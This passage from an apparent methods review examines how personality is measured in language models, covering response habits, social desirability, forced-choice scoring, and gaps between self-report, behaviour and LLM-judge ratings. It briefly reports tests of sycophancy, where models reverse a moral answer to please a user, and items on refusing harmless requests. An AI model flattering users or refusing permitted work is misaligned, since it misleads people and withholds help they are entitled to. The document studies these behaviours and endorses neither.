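Pairs of simulated speakers then discussed who should lead a team meeting, how to distribute medical supplies after a disaster, or whether a neighbour should wear a mask in a supermarket. Every model, tuned or not, received the speaker's type in its prompt. Each model produced 225 dialogues. Three LLM judges marked revealing passages and inferred each speaker's type.

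Judges identified the requested types no more accurately from the fine-tuned models' text than from the original models' text with the same kind of prompt. Fine-tuning made the Qwen models' wording more varied, but text quality was otherwise mostly comparable.

The judges also agreed poorly with each other, so this null result is weak. Suppose a judge reads each dimension correctly 60% of the time. If fine-tuning raised the share of dialogues that display the intended side of a dimension from 70% to 80%, the judge's measured accuracy would rise only from 54% to 56%, which would be easy to miss.

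The scenarios also introduce confounds. Anyone organizing disaster relief may sound decisive, which resembles the judging type, and an argument about masks may make both speakers sound blunt. In one dialogue about a meeting, a judge counted "People think I act like a jerk because I speak plainly" as evidence of thinking over feeling, although this is again explicit self-description and the setting was meant to reveal behaviour.

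The title's question about better social agents is also broader than the evaluation, which covered personality, agreement among judges and text quality. Krabbe and Shi did not score whether the speakers chose a leader or produced a workable plan for the supplies, and a model could portray its personality type perfectly yet be useless at such tasks in a disaster.

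## Errors that different measures share

Two measures of a trait can agree because both detect the trait or because both contain the same error. Most of the evidence about shared errors comes from ordinary instruction-tuned models. Some of these models were given a personality in the prompt, but none were fine-tuned towards a trait. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to trait-trained models, which experimenters deliberately make more different from each other. The same errors could well persist after fine-tuning, though this is mostly a hypothesis.

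### A false profile from agreeing with everything

Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say. Take a model with no particular personality, which would answer 3 to every item on a five-point scale, and add a habit that raises every answer by one point. The model now answers 4 throughout, which counts as 4 on a positively keyed item and 2 on a reverse-keyed one. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the trait score is

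4 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 4 − 2p

The same model therefore gets quite different scores on different scales:

| Scale | Reverse-keyed items | False score |
|---|---|---|
| BFI openness | 2 of 10 | 3.60 |
| BFI extraversion | 3 of 8 | 3.25 |
| BFI agreeableness | 4 of 9 | 3.11 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 extraversion | 25% | 3.50 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 agreeableness | 71% | 2.58 |
| BFI-2, every trait | half | 3.00 |

A model that answers 4 to every item looks open-minded on the BFI, sociable and a little unpleasant on the IPIP-NEO-120, and average on the BFI-2. A model that answers 2 to every item shows the opposite traits on the first two questionnaires and also looks average on the BFI-2.

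Suppose that extraversion training taught a model only this habit. On the IPIP-NEO-120, its extraversion score would rise by 0.50 and its agreeableness score would fall by 0.42, which would look like successful training with some spillover. The BFI would seem to confirm the rise in extraversion. Only the BFI-2, which is balanced, would show no change, and that is a good reason to choose it as the held-out inventory.

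### How much of the difference between models is habit

The worked example uses a simplified version of the response model in Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They treat an answer as the sum of a trait, a habit of preferring one end of the scale, and noise. The trait moves answers to positively keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while the habit moves them in the same direction. If P is a model's average answer to the positively keyed items and R its average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then on a five-point scale

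trait = 3 + (P − R) / 2

habit = (P + R) / 2 − 3

A model with P = 4.2 and R = 3.2 has a trait score of 3.5 and a habit of +0.7.

The same reasoning can be used to test a whole group. P and R should correlate negatively across the group if its members differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in habit. Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared them with 20,993 people. For the five traits, the correlations ranged from −.69 to −.82 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models. The correlations among models stayed positive without the five models that gave the same answer to every item.

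If the correlation is r, habit accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variance that trait and habit produce together. By this formula, that share is 81 to 90% between models and 9 to 16% between people.

Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so simple acquiescence doesn't fully describe the habit. Size made little difference among the open models. The habit was weaker on average in the ten proprietary models, but still present.

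Meyer and colleagues also tested risk questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries, where a model may prefer whichever option is labelled B. Across 29 scales and tasks, items correlated less with each other when a larger share of them were reverse-keyed (a correlation of −.95). Scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had a Cronbach's alpha (a common estimate of reliability, with a maximum of 1) between .85 and .96. On balanced scales, this apparent reliability mostly disappeared. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had reported that models often affirm both an item and its opposite.

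The 81 to 90% depends on how much the models differ in the trait, so it can't be used to predict the figure for trained models. Suppose the habit has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the trait, among untrained models, 0.2. Habit then makes up .25 / (.25 + .04) = 86% of the variance. If an experimenter trains the models to targets spread evenly from 1 to 5, and they reach them, the trait variance rises to 16 / 12 = 1.33 and the habit's share falls to 16%, even if the habit is unchanged and distorts each model's score on an unbalanced scale by as much as before. Training could also strengthen or weaken the habit. Reporting P and R separately, before and after training, would show whether it did either, and needs no new data.

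This habit also can't explain much of the agreement that Serapio-García and colleagues found between two inventories in prompted models. Between 40 and 60% of the items for each IPIP-NEO-300 trait are reverse-keyed, so the habit's effects on the two kinds of item largely cancel, leaving at most a fifth of the effect in the trait score.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, a second critique of Big Five testing, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) covered many more models. They first assessed whether the items make sense for a language model, and found that the original human items were inadequate but adapted ones could be good enough. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five scales correlated at .92 or more, making them practically one scale.

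Differences between models can be measured even if they account for only 3% of the variance in scores. If the other 97% were independent noise, averaging 100 scores per model would give a reliability of (100 × .03) / (1 + 99 × .03) = .76. But models without trait training are a poor sample for validating a Big Five questionnaire, because they hardly differ in the traits it is supposed to measure, and trait training makes them differ more.

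The four scales correlate so highly that they act as one, which is more worrying for trait training. If this persists after fine-tuning, a model trained on one trait will also appear to change on the other three. A response habit could produce such high correlations on unbalanced scales, but so could a general tendency to give socially desirable answers. Zierahn and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since instruction-tuned models scored closer to the socially desirable end than their base versions.

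### Social desirability and forced choice

Balanced keying does not protect against social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A model with this tendency agrees with "Does a thorough job" and disagrees with "Tends to be lazy". Both answers raise its conscientiousness score, and Meyer and colleagues' formulas attribute the whole effect to the trait.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured this tendency by having nine models play 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. The models filled in a questionnaire honestly as each person, then again with instructions to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

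To remedy this, they made the model choose between two statements that sound equally good. Two language models rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and an optimization procedure selected 30 pairs whose ratings differed by at most 0.18. The statements in each pair measured different traits. For example, a model might have to indicate on a seven-point scale whether keeping things tidy or making friends easily describes it better. In this format, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

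The forced-choice format recovered the intended profiles somewhat less well, although most correlations with those profiles were still .50 or higher. Test length may explain part of the loss, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 choices.

Simply counting the choices would introduce a new error. Every point for one trait comes at the expense of another, so the five scores always add up to the same total. The variance of a constant is zero. If each score has variance v and each pair of scores has covariance c, then

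5v + 20c = 0, so c = −v / 4

If the five trait scores had to add up to a fixed total, they would correlate at −.25 on average, even if the traits were unrelated. In a before-and-after matrix, training extraversion would automatically lower the scores on the other traits, and a researcher could mistake this for spillover. Okada and colleagues avoided the problem with a statistical model in which the choice between two statements depends on the difference in their appeal. A statement's appeal is the respondent's trait level multiplied by how strongly the statement reflects that trait. They then estimated the five trait levels that best explain all 30 choices, and these don't have to add up to a fixed total.

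Forced choice should also help with fine-tuned models if the problem is a general shift towards nicer answers, but no study here tested that. It would help much less with a model that has learned which trait it is supposed to show, because the model can pick the statement that fits that trait in every pair. A bias towards the left or right statement could also replace the bias towards agreeing, so researchers should vary the side on which each statement appears.

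### What models say and what they do

Correcting a questionnaire for response habits still leaves the question of whether its scores predict anything else the model does. The researchers behind *The Personality Illusion* gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then tested their behaviour:

- In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried a penalty.
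- In a test of implicit bias, it matched names from different social groups with good and bad words.
- In a test of honesty, it stated its confidence in factual answers, then stated it again on review.
- In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma before and after a user gave the opposite opinion.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82% and was the only model clearly above chance.

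On its own, this is weak evidence against the questionnaires, because broad traits predict single behaviours poorly in people too. The experiment with persona prompts provides stronger evidence. The researchers told some models to be agreeable, then tested whether agreeableness scores and sycophancy each predicted which models had received that prompt. In the main comparison, an agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that a model had received the prompt by about 52 (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. With one of three styles of prompt, sycophancy did predict which models had received it, but only weakly. A prompt for self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

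The persona prompts changed the answers a great deal but hardly affected behaviour. In people, trait-behaviour correlations rarely exceed .20. If a correlation of .20 held for prompted changes, a prompt that raised agreeableness by two standard deviations should raise the related behaviour by about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a visible effect. However, the experiment covers only two pairs of trait and task, and an agreeable person wouldn't necessarily change their mind about a moral dilemma to please someone.

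It is unclear whether the same gap appears after fine-tuning. A persona prompt adds a description that the model can repeat when asked about itself, while training changes weights that the model uses for every task. The baselines in the *FATE-5* comparison suggest that trained models can have the opposite problem, producing recognizable dialogue but scoring poorly on questionnaires.

### Narrower questions and shared conversations

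Most of the same researchers later argued that the first test was not a fair test of self-reports. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked about specific intentions, following the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. An item might read "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", rather than ask whether the model is cautious. They also put the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, then repeated the test on the same models with the two in separate conversations.

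With both changes, the average correlation between self-report and behaviour was .40 on the card game, sycophancy and honesty. Big Five scores still predicted nothing, with correlations of .07 at most. Separating the conversations gave a more mixed picture:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
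| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The last column is the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements. For sycophancy it is close to zero, although the self-reports were fairly stable (.59). The questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour because its items described a policy, such as holding to one's own view, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just been asked about. When the questionnaire was given in a separate conversation, the link between it and the behaviour disappeared.

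Kocielnik and colleagues compare the .40 with a typical correlation of about .47 between intention and behaviour in people. But the human correlation is across different people, while theirs is within one model at a time, across about 54 combinations of settings and prompts. Much of their correlation could therefore arise only because both measures respond to the prompt. The .40 is also an average that leaves out the implicit bias task, in which stronger stated intentions to be fair went with more biased behaviour. Including that task lowers the average to .25.

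Of the 11 models, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Persona prompts didn't restore the link in the other nine. They often made self-reports more stable from one conversation to the next, but without a corresponding change in behaviour.

The reply is convincing that broad traits are the wrong tool for predicting a specific act, but less convincing as a defence of self-report. It suggests two precautions for trait training. Researchers should run the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate conversations, because otherwise the first can act as a prompt for the second. They should also compare narrow measures with each other, such as a questionnaire facet like assertiveness with how often the model objects to a bad plan. Fine-tuned weights are present in every conversation, so the link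 between questionnaire answers and behaviour may hold up better across separate conversations than it did here, but this needs to be tested.

### Self-report, people and judges on the same 25 models

Human inventories ask about parties and moods, so a poor match with behaviour might only mean that the questions don't suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things that models actually do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 direct statements produced five scales:

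- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness: caution, and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: original, confident and opinionated replies.
- Verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers.

All five scales were highly reliable, with an alpha of at least .93. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three LLM judges rated all of them, leaving out replies by models from their own developer, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

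| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judges agree moderately well about how the models behave, but the models' own answers match neither group's ratings. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, where Llama 4 Maverick's own answers gave it a score slightly below average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

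Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this. Their reliability ranged from .31 to .62, but correcting for it leaves four of the five correlations between −.18 and .26. The correlation for verbosity rises to .71 after correction, but with 25 models, the uncorrected value of .40 is compatible with no relation. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote.

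Self-report scores didn't even agree across formats. Contreras wrote 60 items that each describe a situation and offer four responses, covering the same behaviours as the direct statements. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07.

The table contains three validity diagonals of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. A full matrix would also include the correlations between different scales across methods, such as self-reported boldness with rated verbosity. Contreras uses the term "multitrait-multimethod" for a different table, which correlates the five new scales with the Big Five. That table has no validity diagonal, because both sets of scores are self-reports and no trait appears in both.

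The largest correlation in Contreras's study, .53 between boldness and extraversion, may also partly reflect response habits. The full BFI extraversion scale had an alpha of only .17, so Contreras kept just the positively keyed items, whose alpha was .93. By Meyer and colleagues' argument, these are the items on which a habit of agreeing and the trait itself produce the same answers. The boldness scale also has few reversed items, so a habit of agreeing would raise both scores.

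### Why two language models may agree

On responsiveness, self-report matched the judges (.53) much better than it matched people (.18), even though people and judges agreed with each other (.59). A shared bias can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose the judges' scores depend partly on how responsive a reply really is, T, and partly on something else, B, that language models tend to approve of. With invented weights, where T and B are unrelated and every score has a variance of 1:

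- Judges: 0.6 T + 0.7 B + error
- People: 0.8 T + error
- Self-report: 0.7 B + error

Judges and people then correlate at .6 × .8 = .48, self-report and judges at .7 × .7 = .49, and self-report and people at zero. A researcher who had only self-report and the judges would see good convergent validity, although self-report contains no information about the trait.

B could be a common idea of what a good assistant sounds like. Developers train most chat models towards similar preferences, on overlapping text and sometimes on each other's output. A model that has learned this idea well may describe itself as adaptive and engaged, and also write in a way that another language model rates as such. People may care more about whether the reply answered the question. Contreras found that the match between self-report and judges survived controls for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so B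 isn't just one of those.

The evidence for a shared bias is suggestive at best. The difference between .53 and .18 has a p-value of .042, not corrected for the five scales examined. Averaged over all five, self-report matches the judges hardly better than it matches people (.13 and .09). The human ratings were also based on far fewer replies than the judges' ratings. Correcting for the human ratings' unreliability raises the .18 to .26, which narrows the gap, though the judges' figure is still uncorrected.

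If one common factor explained all three measures, self-reports should correlate with people's ratings at no less than the product of their correlations with the third measure, .53 × .59 = .31. The observed correlation is lower, at .18, but with only 25 models the difference could easily be chance.

Adding more judges would not remove such a bias. Averaging cancels the errors judges make independently but leaves the ones they share, so judges can agree closely and still be biased in the same way. Hunter and colleagues' spillover scores come from a single judge, and adding judges would not remove a shared bias from those scores either.

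The most likely shared bias in measures of trait-trained models is a stereotype. If one language model writes the examples of extraverted speech, the trained model learns that model's stereotype of an extravert, and an LLM judge may recognize it more readily than a person would. The existing human ratings are somewhat reassuring. People identified the intended speaker in *FATE-5* dialogues about as often as the LLM judges did, and psychologists' ratings of PsychAdapter's texts largely agreed with Claude's. But those models were trained toward widely spaced targets, and a bias that hardly matters at that spacing could matter a good deal when measuring small differences or spillover.

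Human ratings of the same texts are the most direct check, and they needn't be expensive. Contreras paid raters $2.50 each, so the 151 whose ratings he used cost less than $400 before fees. The number of models is a greater constraint, since he estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.
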